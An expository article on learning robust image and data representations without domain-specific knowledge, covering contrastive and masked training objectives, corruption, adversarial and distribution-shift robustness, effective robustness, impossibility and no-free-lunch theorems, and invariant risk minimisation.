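# Robust representation learning without domain-specific knowledge

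## What counts as robustness, and what counts as domain knowledge?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as photographs or sound recordings, into lists of numbers that make later predictions easy. The network that does this is called the encoder, and its output is the representation. A representation is robust if the models built on it keep working when the data change, for example when images come from a different camera or hospital, or are taken in fog. Researchers have often achieved robustness by building in domain-specific knowledge, meaning things they already knew about the data, such as that a cat can be recoloured in a photograph and still be a cat. They have refined this knowledge over many years for photographs but have much less of it for most other kinds of data, so a good deal of research tries to find out how well training can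 work without it.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a well-known method for training an image encoder without labels. SimCLR makes two distorted copies of each photograph by random cropping, recolouring and blurring, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar representations. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so Chen and colleagues suspect that without recolouring, an encoder could match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. When they raised the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

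In *MoCo-CXR*, Sowrirajan, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted a close relative of SimCLR to chest X-rays. They dropped the colour changes because X-rays are grey, and changing the hue of a grey image does nothing. They also dropped cropping and blurring, because a disease may occupy only a few pixels and a crop can cut it out. They used small rotations and horizontal flips instead, chosen partly from clinical knowledge. With labels for only 0.1% of the training images, a simple classifier on their representation detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.776 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.683 for a representation learned from everyday photographs.

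Experts did not agree on which distortions suit medical images. In *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays*, van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023) tried the distortions singly and in pairs, and found cropping the most useful. Cropping plus changes of brightness and contrast gave 0.760, against 0.668 with no distortion. Their datasets and training method differ from those of Sowrirajan and colleagues, so the results don't cleanly refute the worry about crops, but they suggest it is overstated. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a recipe that keeps colour distortion for grey X-rays and mammograms, with an extra step that first evens out the contrast. Colour distortion can still alter a grey image because in these recipes it usually includes changes of brightness and contrast.

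### Encoders and the objectives that train them

An encoder like the one Chen and colleagues used turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output, a test called a linear probe. If the probe does well, the numbers contain the information it needs in an easily usable form. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new task. Transfer means using an encoder on a dataset or task other than the one it was trained on.

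Which representation performs better can depend on the test. In the X-ray experiments of Sowrirajan and colleagues, the specialised representation was clearly better under a linear probe with few labels. After fine-tuning with all the labels, models initialised from either representation reached an AUC of 0.942. A claim that one representation is better is therefore incomplete without the test and the number of labels.

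Training an encoder on unlabelled data requires a task made from the data themselves, which is what "self-supervised" means. Two families of task dominate. SimCLR belongs to the contrastive family. Take a batch of *N* images and make two distorted copies, or views, of each, which gives 2*N* views. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

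Here *z* is the output of a small extra network that sits on top of the representation during training and that Chen and colleagues discard afterwards. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in the same direction. The numerator measures how similar the two partners are, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over every other view in the batch. The loss is close to zero only if the partner is far more similar than everything else. With 4,096 images in a batch, the model has to pick out one view among 8,191. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how heavily the most similar non-partner views count.

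The objective is generic in the sense that this formula does not refer to images and would work unchanged on speech or protein sequences. All the domain knowledge is in the rule for making views, which the formula does not specify.

Masked prediction, the other family, hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. BERT, an influential language model, learned from text with about 15% of the words hidden. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, carried the idea over to photographs. They cut each image into square patches, remove most of them at random, and pass only the remainder through the encoder. A second, smaller network then reconstructs the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches:

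$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_p - x_p \rVert^2$$

where *M* is the set of hidden pixels, *x* the true value and *x̂* the reconstruction.

Masking patches largely does away with designed distortions. Without any augmentation (the general name for distorting training inputs on purpose), the fine-tuned network of He and colleagues reached 84.0% on ImageNet, against 84.9% with random crops. Adding colour changes to the crops made it slightly worse. The gap was wider with a linear probe, which reached 65.7% without augmentation and 73.5% with crops. The choice of how much to hide also depends on a fact about photographs. The best share was around 75%, five times BERT's figure, and He and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a missing patch is much easier to guess from its neighbours than a missing word. At low masking shares, the linear probe's accuracy fell as far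 as 54.6%.

### Four kinds of robustness

A model can be robust in one respect and fragile in another, and the literature uses the same word for at least four properties.

Common corruptions are everyday damage to an input. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of damage (noise, blur, snow, compression and so on) to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. What they measure is an average. For a classifier *f* and corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C*, corruption robustness is

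$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

that is, the chance of a correct answer averaged over the kinds of damage. One can also skip the classifier and measure how far the representation itself moves. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, did this by finding the smallest ball that contains the representations of all edited versions of one image. They applied nine ordinary edits to six large encoders, among them CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and found the encoders generally not robust. Blur of the frosted-glass sort cut the ImageNet accuracy of one classifier by 9.4%.

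Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. The average gives way to the worst case:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_p < b\big)$$

The attacker can choose any change δ within a budget *b* and tailors it to this particular model. The norm *p* determines which changes count as small. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than *b*, while the ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change and allows a few pixels to change a lot. The set of permitted changes is called the threat model.

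In a natural distribution shift, the new images are unmodified but were collected in a different way. For example, ImageNetV2 is a second test set gathered by following the original ImageNet procedure. Most ImageNet models still lose about 12 percentage points on it, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). People do about equally well on both sets. Other such test sets contain sketches, or household objects in strange positions.

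A spurious correlation is a relationship between a property and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, a classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time in training, but 50% of the time on a test set where every combination of bird and background is equally common. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (water birds do live near water) from those created by the collection process, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on pictures of one class. A model that relies on either kind has taken a shortcut.

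The borders between the four kinds of robustness are not perfectly sharp. Fog in a photograph is a common corruption if a program added it and a natural shift if the weather caused it. But there are good reasons to keep the four apart. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including corruptions and attacks, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shift. Improving one kind of robustness can also weaken another. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that training on adversarial examples under the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm increases a model's reliance on spurious features. Under ℓ∞, this happened only when the spurious features were larger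 in scale than the real ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that ℓ∞ perturbations can instead reduce this reliance when the spurious correlation is moderately strong. That result comes from a simplified mathematical model and artificial data, so how often it holds for real images is an open question. Knowing that a model is adversarially robust is therefore not enough to predict how it will handle a spurious correlation like the one in the water birds example.

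### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on standard test data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too, even without any special robustness. A new method that scores three points higher on ImageNetV2 may therefore just be a better classifier. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for this, and most later work on natural shift uses it.

They start from 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique, and plot each model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the ordinary one. Both axes use the logit scale, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale the points lie close to a straight line, for ImageNetV2 almost exactly so. Call β(*a*) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy *a*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

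$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

As an example with invented numbers, if the fitted line is logit(shifted) = logit(ordinary) − ln 2, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A standard model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy under the shift. One with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

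| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Shifted ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 66% | 60% | +6 points | 0.88 |
| B | 90% | 78% | 81.8% | −3.8 points | 0.87 |
| C | 90% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 | 0.91 |

C is the best choice for classifying shifted data today, with B as the fallback. A is the one to study for a technique that produces robustness.

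The last column uses a second definition of effective robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. By that measure C, a standard model, scores higher than A. The ratio can be useful, but it does not remove the influence of ordinary accuracy, and values under the two definitions are not comparable.

High effective robustness (ρ) is not enough on its own, because a technique can raise ρ while making the model less accurate on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when the technique is applied. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than the line predicts, but they started from a much lower accuracy. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points,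 yet for one common architecture their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

The measure also depends on its baseline. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its makers selected because one particular model got them wrong, a single line does not fit the results, so Taori and colleagues had to fit it in two pieces. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the measure also relies on one ordinary test set. This is a problem when one model was trained on ImageNet and another on web data, because ImageNet is then ordinary data for only the first model.

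### Two meanings of "domain"

"Domain" has more than one meaning in this literature. *DABS* (Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for self-supervised methods, uses it to mean a kind of data, and its seven domains include English text, speech, chest X-rays and readings from wearable sensors. In research on "domain generalisation", it means one source of data within a kind. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) defines domain generalisation as making a model robust on future domains from which it had no samples in training, and contrasts it with domain adaptation, where some data from the new source are available.

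Here, a *field* is a kind of data, such as video or audio, and an *environment* is one source of data within a field. "Domain-specific knowledge" has its usual meaning, knowledge about the field. A method can work across environments and still depend heavily on such knowledge. *Towards Multimodal Domain Generalization with Few Labels* (2026) presents a method meant to work in unseen environments, but its training recipe contains separate hand-designed distortions for video, audio and optical flow, such as mirroring video and shifting the pitch of audio.

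### Where knowledge of the field enters

Working "without domain knowledge" is usually a matter of degree. Feeding data into a network already takes some knowledge, because someone has to decide how to divide the data, such as splitting text into word pieces or images into patches. Even Tamkin and colleagues, whose rules forbid distortions that vary between domains, allow each domain its own input module. Choosing what share of the input to mask also requires little domain knowledge, since a few trial runs are enough to find a good value.

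Architecture can encode a stronger assumption about the data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built an image network in which turning the input by 90 degrees rearranges the representation in a predictable way. Across nine datasets, it beat the ordinary version by 10.26 points when both were trained from scratch. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the images instead lowered its score by 7.71 points. When both networks were first trained on ImageNet, the one with built-in symmetry trailed by 2.84 points. The same knowledge therefore helped or hurt depending on how it was introduced and how much data there was. Hölzl and colleagues estimate the break-even point at about 267,000 training images, a rough figure because it rests on only nine datasets. Whether the images themselves had the symmetry mattered little, since aircraft photographs,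 which have a clear right way up, gained 27.87 points, while tissue slides, which have none, gained 1.85.

Choosing augmentations requires more domain knowledge, because someone must list the changes that do not alter an input's meaning. Informed people can easily disagree about that list, as the X-ray case shows.

The choice of data is harder to classify. A model can learn from web images that fog doesn't change what an object is, even though nobody specified this, because the images include foggy scenes with correct captions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge web dataset, and easily found images that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data may therefore do well on that benchmark because the corruptions are familiar. To avoid this problem, they designed six deliberately bizarre distortions, and models that had all done well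 on ImageNet-C differed widely in how well they handled them. Curated datasets reflect more explicit decisions, including which classes exist.

Environment labels record where each example came from, such as which hospital or scanner. They often take no extra work to collect because the information is already in the file. But using them to train for stability relies on the substantive assumption that whatever differs between the hospitals should not affect the diagnosis.

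The most extreme kind of domain knowledge is knowledge of the test itself. Anyone who trains against attacks has to pick a threat model, and Moayeri and colleagues show that the choice of norm alone can change the side effects. The same problem is less obvious with benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their test, but *Viewmaker Networks* (Tamkin, Wu and Goodman, 2020) points out that the standard SimCLR distortions overlap with those in CIFAR-10-C, the version of the test for small images. Both include blurring and changes of brightness and contrast. And although the SimCLR encoder learned without labels, Chen and colleagues used labels to tune its training, since they compared distortions by linear probes on ImageNet.

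## Can a representation be robust if nothing is assumed about the new data?

A method that used no knowledge of the data would have to work on any new data. Two theorems published in 2022 show that no method can guarantee this. One is about inputs that never occurred in training, and the other is about training data in which a stable and an unstable feature look alike.

### What an ideal representation would look like

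Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, ask which representations would let a classifier trained in one environment (the source) work in any other (the target). To set aside errors that come from having too few examples, they suppose that the learner knows the source distribution exactly. They then score a representation *Z* of the input *X*, used to predict the label *Y*, by its idealised risk:

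$$R_{\mathrm{IDG}}[Y \mid Z] = \mathbb{E}_{D_s, D_t}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}^*_{D_s}} R_h^{D_t}[Y \mid Z]\Big]$$

Here *h* is a predictor that turns the representation into a label, and the set 𝓗* contains every predictor with the lowest possible error on the source. Several predictors can tie because they may differ only on values of *Z* that never occur in the source. The supremum takes the one with the highest error on the target, since a learner could not rule it out using the source data. The expectation then averages over pairs of source and target.

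Ruan and colleagues make two assumptions about how the environments relate. The best prediction for a given input must be the same wherever that input occurs, and every environment must call for the same set of best predictions. If accuracy is the measure, the latter means only that each label turns up somewhere in each environment. Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 states that a representation is optimal if and only if it solves

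$$\min_{p_{Z\mid X}} R[Y \mid Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{supp}(p_{Z \mid d}) = \mathrm{supp}(p_Z) \ \text{ for every environment } d$$

The objective is to minimise the lowest average error that a single predictor can reach across all environments, so the representation must stay predictive in every environment. The representation must also have the same support, written supp, in every environment. The support is the set of values that the representation takes with non-zero probability.

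Suppose the source contains photographs of cats and dogs and the target contains sketches. If the encoder gives sketches numbers that no photograph produces, a predictor can be perfect on photographs and still label every sketch wrongly. Matching the supports rules out such numbers. A representation that gives every input the same numbers also has matching supports but is useless, so the theorem needs both conditions.

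Most earlier methods tried to equalise the whole distribution of representations across environments, which is more than the theorem requires. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, a good representation will produce "sick" values more often there, so the two hospitals can have the same set of values but not the same frequencies.

Optimal representations exist under these assumptions, and their idealised risk is as low as that of the best predictor working from the raw inputs. The existence proof assigns each input a code for its best prediction, so constructing that encoder already requires solving the task. Finding an optimal encoder through Theorem 1 requires labelled data from all environments, which the learner lacks. Ruan and colleagues propose replacing the labels with augmentations that keep the meaning and hide the environment, such as text captions.

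### A bad target for every good one

Without information about the target, a learned representation can do worse than a constant one, which only lets a classifier predict the most common label in the source. Ruan and colleagues prove that for every target of unseen inputs on which a learned representation beats a constant one, there are many targets on which it does worse.

The proof constructs the bad target. Suppose most of the source photographs show dogs, so the constant representation always leads to the answer "dog". If the learned representation does better on some set of sketches, it must lead to a different answer, say "cat", for at least one sketch *x*. Now suppose that *x* makes up a share 1 − δ of the target data and its correct label is "dog", while the remaining share δ looks just like the source. The learned representation is wrong on at least 1 − δ of this target, and the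 constant one is wrong on at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the learned representation has at least 90% error and the constant one at most 10%. The target satisfies both assumptions because *x* never occurred in the source, so the source data doesn't determine its label.

The "many" in this result is weaker than it sounds. For an encoder without randomness, there are infinitely many bad targets, one for each δ between zero and one half, but they are all variations on one contrived case in which a single odd drawing makes up most of the data. The proof does not compare how likely good and bad targets are. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why specialised methods had failed to beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks. That is possible, but the theorem applies equally to ordinary training, so it does not by itself imply that the two would perform equally well or that either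 would do better.

### Two features that pooled data cannot tell apart

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, reach their impossibility result without any unseen inputs. They consider data from several environments, with no record of which environment each example came from. They define an invariant feature as a direct cause of the label, so its relation to the label stays the same when other things change, while a spurious feature's relation may not.

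Their example has a binary label *Y*, two binary features *X*₁ and *X*₂, and two environments of equal size. The invariant feature is *X*₁ in process A and *X*₂ in process B. The figures show how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | *X*₁, process A | *X*₂, process A | *X*₁, process B | *X*₂, process B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Environment 2 | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
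| Pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The averages are the same, but a learner also sees how the features occur together, so the full table of combinations has to match too. Within each environment, whether one feature is right is independent of whether the other is. In process A, the chance that both agree with the label is therefore 0.75 × 0.80 in the first environment and 0.75 × 0.90 in the second, which averages to 0.6375. In process B, the two products are 0.80 × 0.85 and 0.70 × 0.85, and they also average to 0.6375. The other combinations work out in the same way:

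| Combination | Pooled probability, A and B alike |
|---|---|
| Both features agree with the label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 |
| Only *X*₁ agrees | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| Only *X*₂ agrees | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| Neither agrees | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

Since the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both processes, these four numbers are all that can be learned from the pooled data. More data would only make their estimates more precise.

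The difference matters if, in a new environment, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The most accurate rule on the pooled data is to follow *X*₂, which is right 85% of the time. In the new environment, this rule is still right 85% of the time if process B produced the data, but only 10% if process A did. Following *X*₁ instead gives 75% under A and 10% under B. We could tell which process produced the data if the environments were recorded, because only the invariant feature agrees with the label at the same rate in both environments.

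Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalises the example. For any pooled distribution with invariant features *X*ᵥ and spurious features *X*ₛ, there is another process that generates the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features, including something that was spurious in the original. A method for finding stable features in pooled data therefore needs an extra assumption. Methods that guess the missing environments, for instance, may rely on the assumption that an ordinary model picks up the spurious feature first. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

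### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out guarantees that would hold in every possible world. A method can still do well in the actual world, which seems fairly benign. The ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues plotted lost some accuracy on new photographs, but the loss was regular, with the models falling close to a straight line on the plot. This regularity would be very surprising if the labels of unseen images were as arbitrary as in the proof by Ruan and colleagues.

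The two-feature example is harder to dismiss because both processes are plausible. *X*₁ could be a shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray, and *X*₂ a mark left by the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. A radiologist would know which to trust, but only by using domain-specific knowledge that isn't in the table.

No-free-lunch theorems show that a learner can do better than chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting. If a function assigns one of *k* labels to each of *n* inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of *m* inputs, then exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly 1/*k* of those functions.

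In their example, inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data. One is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which sends 0 to 0. Another is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, which sends 0 to 9. Most people prefer the first, but it is hard to say what in the data supports that choice. According to statistical theory, choosing from a small class of functions helps avoid overfitting. The straight lines form a class of 361 functions, but there is also a class of 361 cubics that contains the second function, and the theory does not determine which small class to use.

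Experience with earlier problems does not settle the question either, because guessing the next function from the previous ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) extends the warning to shifted data. Its no-free-lunch theorem shows that guarantees depend not only on the set of candidate functions but also on the structure that connects seen data to unseen data. Anyone who claims that a learner will generalise therefore has to explain why the seen data is informative about the unseen data.

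One might reply that nobody takes all functions seriously, and that a mild assumption such as smoothness should be enough. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show why it is not. Between −π and π, the sine function and a certain polynomial of degree 9 differ by less than 1.1%. Both are perfectly smooth, but beyond π they separate rapidly. If two candidates differ by at most ε on average (in the root-mean-square sense) and a learner has *n* examples with noise of size σ, then no test can be right about both candidates with a probability above

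$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is 69%, when guessing gives 50%. At 10,000 examples the limit is practically 100% and these two candidates may be distinguishable, but others lie closer together.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a small network on noiseless sine values between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% inside that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network given sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x* had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) always lies on the same circle, so the new inputs fall on values already covered in training. This is the matching support that Ruan and colleagues describe, and whoever chose the inputs knew that the function repeats and how often. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same predictions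 would have been off by 99.8%.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one very general assumption, that real data have simple structure, does much to make learning possible. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Almost all possible data are complex in this sense, since at most one bit string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Classical no-free-lunch theorems average over all datasets equally, so they are mostly about data with no pattern to learn.

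Real datasets tend to be more regular than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, and most came out far shorter than random labels would. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised well on them, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models, including some with random, untrained weights, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones. These results are good evidence that one learner can work in many fields.

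It is much weaker evidence about robustness. The guarantee behind the argument says that with probability 1 − δ, a classifier *h* trained on *n* examples satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *R̂* is its error in training, *R* its error on fresh data, and *K* the length of its description in bits. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe and learned from a million examples will, with 95% probability, do at most about six points worse on fresh data than in training. But "fresh" means drawn from the same distribution. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish their subject from failure on shifted or adversarial inputs. A preference for simplicity does not resolve the two-feature example either, since processes A and B have the same form and take three numbers each to specify.

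Ebtekar and colleagues object that the argument gives no language for measuring simplicity and no reason why past success should continue. Their answer builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program has weight *w*, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most log(1/*w*), however long the data sequence is. A program of 1,000 bits gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its total loss can be at most about 1,000 bits lower than the mixture's.

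To deal with the choice of language, Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult a store *q* of everything the learner can already look up, which may include other languages, datasets and trained models. They prove that for any competing predictor *p* and any data *x*,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + \text{constant}$$

The left side is how much more the universal predictor loses than the competitor. The term on the right measures the information about *x* that the competitor contains and *q* does not. The competitor can do much better only if its builders gave it information about the data that the universal predictor could not look up. In this account, domain knowledge is information, and it doesn't matter whether an expert writes it into the program or the learner finds it in the store.

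In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is sceptical of the whole programme. The method cannot run on any computer, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that this is unavoidable, because no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that always continues with a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, although the sequence follows a rule. Sterkenburg adds that changing the reference language can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor. He also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictors succeed, because the same family of predictors can be defined without mentioning short descriptions, and they succeed because they give some weight to every candidate.

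Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor is an ideal and that it may predict badly, but they guarantee that no realistic alternative would do much better. Their reply on the choice of language is reasonable up to a point, since a learner that already has a better language can use it. For robust representations, a more practical limit is that the guarantee assumes the learner sees each correct answer before making the next prediction. If one predictor relies on *X*₁ and another on *X*₂, an equal-weight mixture of the two ends up at most one bit behind the better one, because the first few labels from a new environment show which predictor is more accurate. A frozen encoder and classifier used at a new hospital without any labels get no such correction.

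### How many environments are enough?

A more modest assumption is that the new environment and the old ones are all drawn at random from the same fixed distribution. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume this in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, and also assume that at least one rule in the class under consideration works acceptably in every environment. They require nothing else about how the environments resemble each other.

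The number of environments a learner must see then depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. It is defined for an error threshold τ and a margin α, for example 30% and 10%. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some rule in the class has an error below τ − α (20%) in every environment of one group and above τ (30%) in every environment of the other. The dimension *d* is the size of the largest such set. When the dimension is high, success in some environments is weak evidence of success in the rest. The dimension is 1 if all environments are sufficiently similar.

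The learner that Dwork and colleagues analyse picks the rule whose worst error across the observed environments is smallest. After *n* environments, the share of new environments in which this rule exceeds the threshold is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order

$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

and no algorithm can do much better in general. They also show that *d* is at most of the order of *v* log(1/α), where *v* is the VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's complexity (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way). Any class that is learnable in one environment is therefore learnable across environments in this sense.

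Ordinary training on the pooled data can fail here. Suppose one rule has 30% error in every environment, while another has no errors in half the environments and 50% error in the rest. Ordinary training chooses the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it does no better than a coin flip in half the environments. Avoiding this requires knowing which environment each example came from.

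*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a less encouraging result for environments of arbitrary form. The relevant VC dimension can be infinite, which rules out the usual argument that performance on observed environments carries over to new ones. For linear rules, a finite number of observed environments suffices if the data within each class are Gaussian in every environment. The margin α probably explains much of the difference from the result of Dwork and colleagues, whose bound also grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero.

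Random sampling is itself a strong assumption about the new data. Hospitals that supply training data tend to be large and well funded, so they are hardly a random sample of all hospitals. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) therefore drop this assumption and let an adversary choose the environments. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the observed hospitals might all be identical and the new one quite different. They instead offer a guarantee relative to the rules whose error is at most a limit β in every observed hospital. The learner must do about as well in the new hospital as the worst of these rules.

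The strength of this guarantee depends on which rules meet the error limit. In process A of the two-feature example, following *X*₁ gives 25% error in both environments, while following *X*₂ gives 20% and 10%. Any limit that admits the stable rule, *X*₁, therefore also admits the spurious one, *X*₂. In a new environment where *X*₂ is right only 10% of the time, the guarantee allows 90% error. Choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error across the two original environments would also select *X*₂. Environment labels are useful here only if the method selects rules for stability rather than low error.

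To achieve the relative guarantee, the learner also needs a number of labelled examples proportional to *kv* (ignoring logarithmic factors), where *k* is the number of hospitals and *v* is the VC dimension of the class. If surviving rules may fail in a fraction γ of the hospitals, the factor *k* becomes 1/γ. Tolerating failure in 1% of them therefore saves data only when there are more than about 100 hospitals. Labelled examples from the new hospital do not lower the worst-case requirement until there are enough of them to train a classifier there from scratch.

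## Do objectives that look for stable features beat ordinary training?

In process A of the two-feature example, ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) relies on the spurious feature because that gives fewer errors. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed selecting features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

Their running example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier can do well by using the landscape. But if 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the relation between grass and cows varies, and a comparison of the two countries reveals this. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every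 environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

Here Φ is the encoder, *w* the classifier on top of it and *R*ᵉ the average error in environment *e*. Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment at every step of training, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

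$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and *w* is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient measures how fast the error in environment *e* would change if we scaled all predictions up or down slightly. When λ = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

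Process A shows how the penalty works. The spurious feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so the best log-odds for predicting from it are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. No single value is best in both, so the penalty is positive. The invariant feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so the best log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both and the penalty is zero.

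The method needs environment labels, so somebody who knows the data has to decide which recorded differences count as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a random split is useless because both halves follow the same distribution, while a split by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation one is looking for. In an extreme case, if one group held all the sick patients and the other all the healthy ones, every symptom would have a different relation to the diagnosis in each group, and none would look stable. Routine data handling can also erase the information needed to label environments. For example, the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection came from different writers, but its makers shuffled them.

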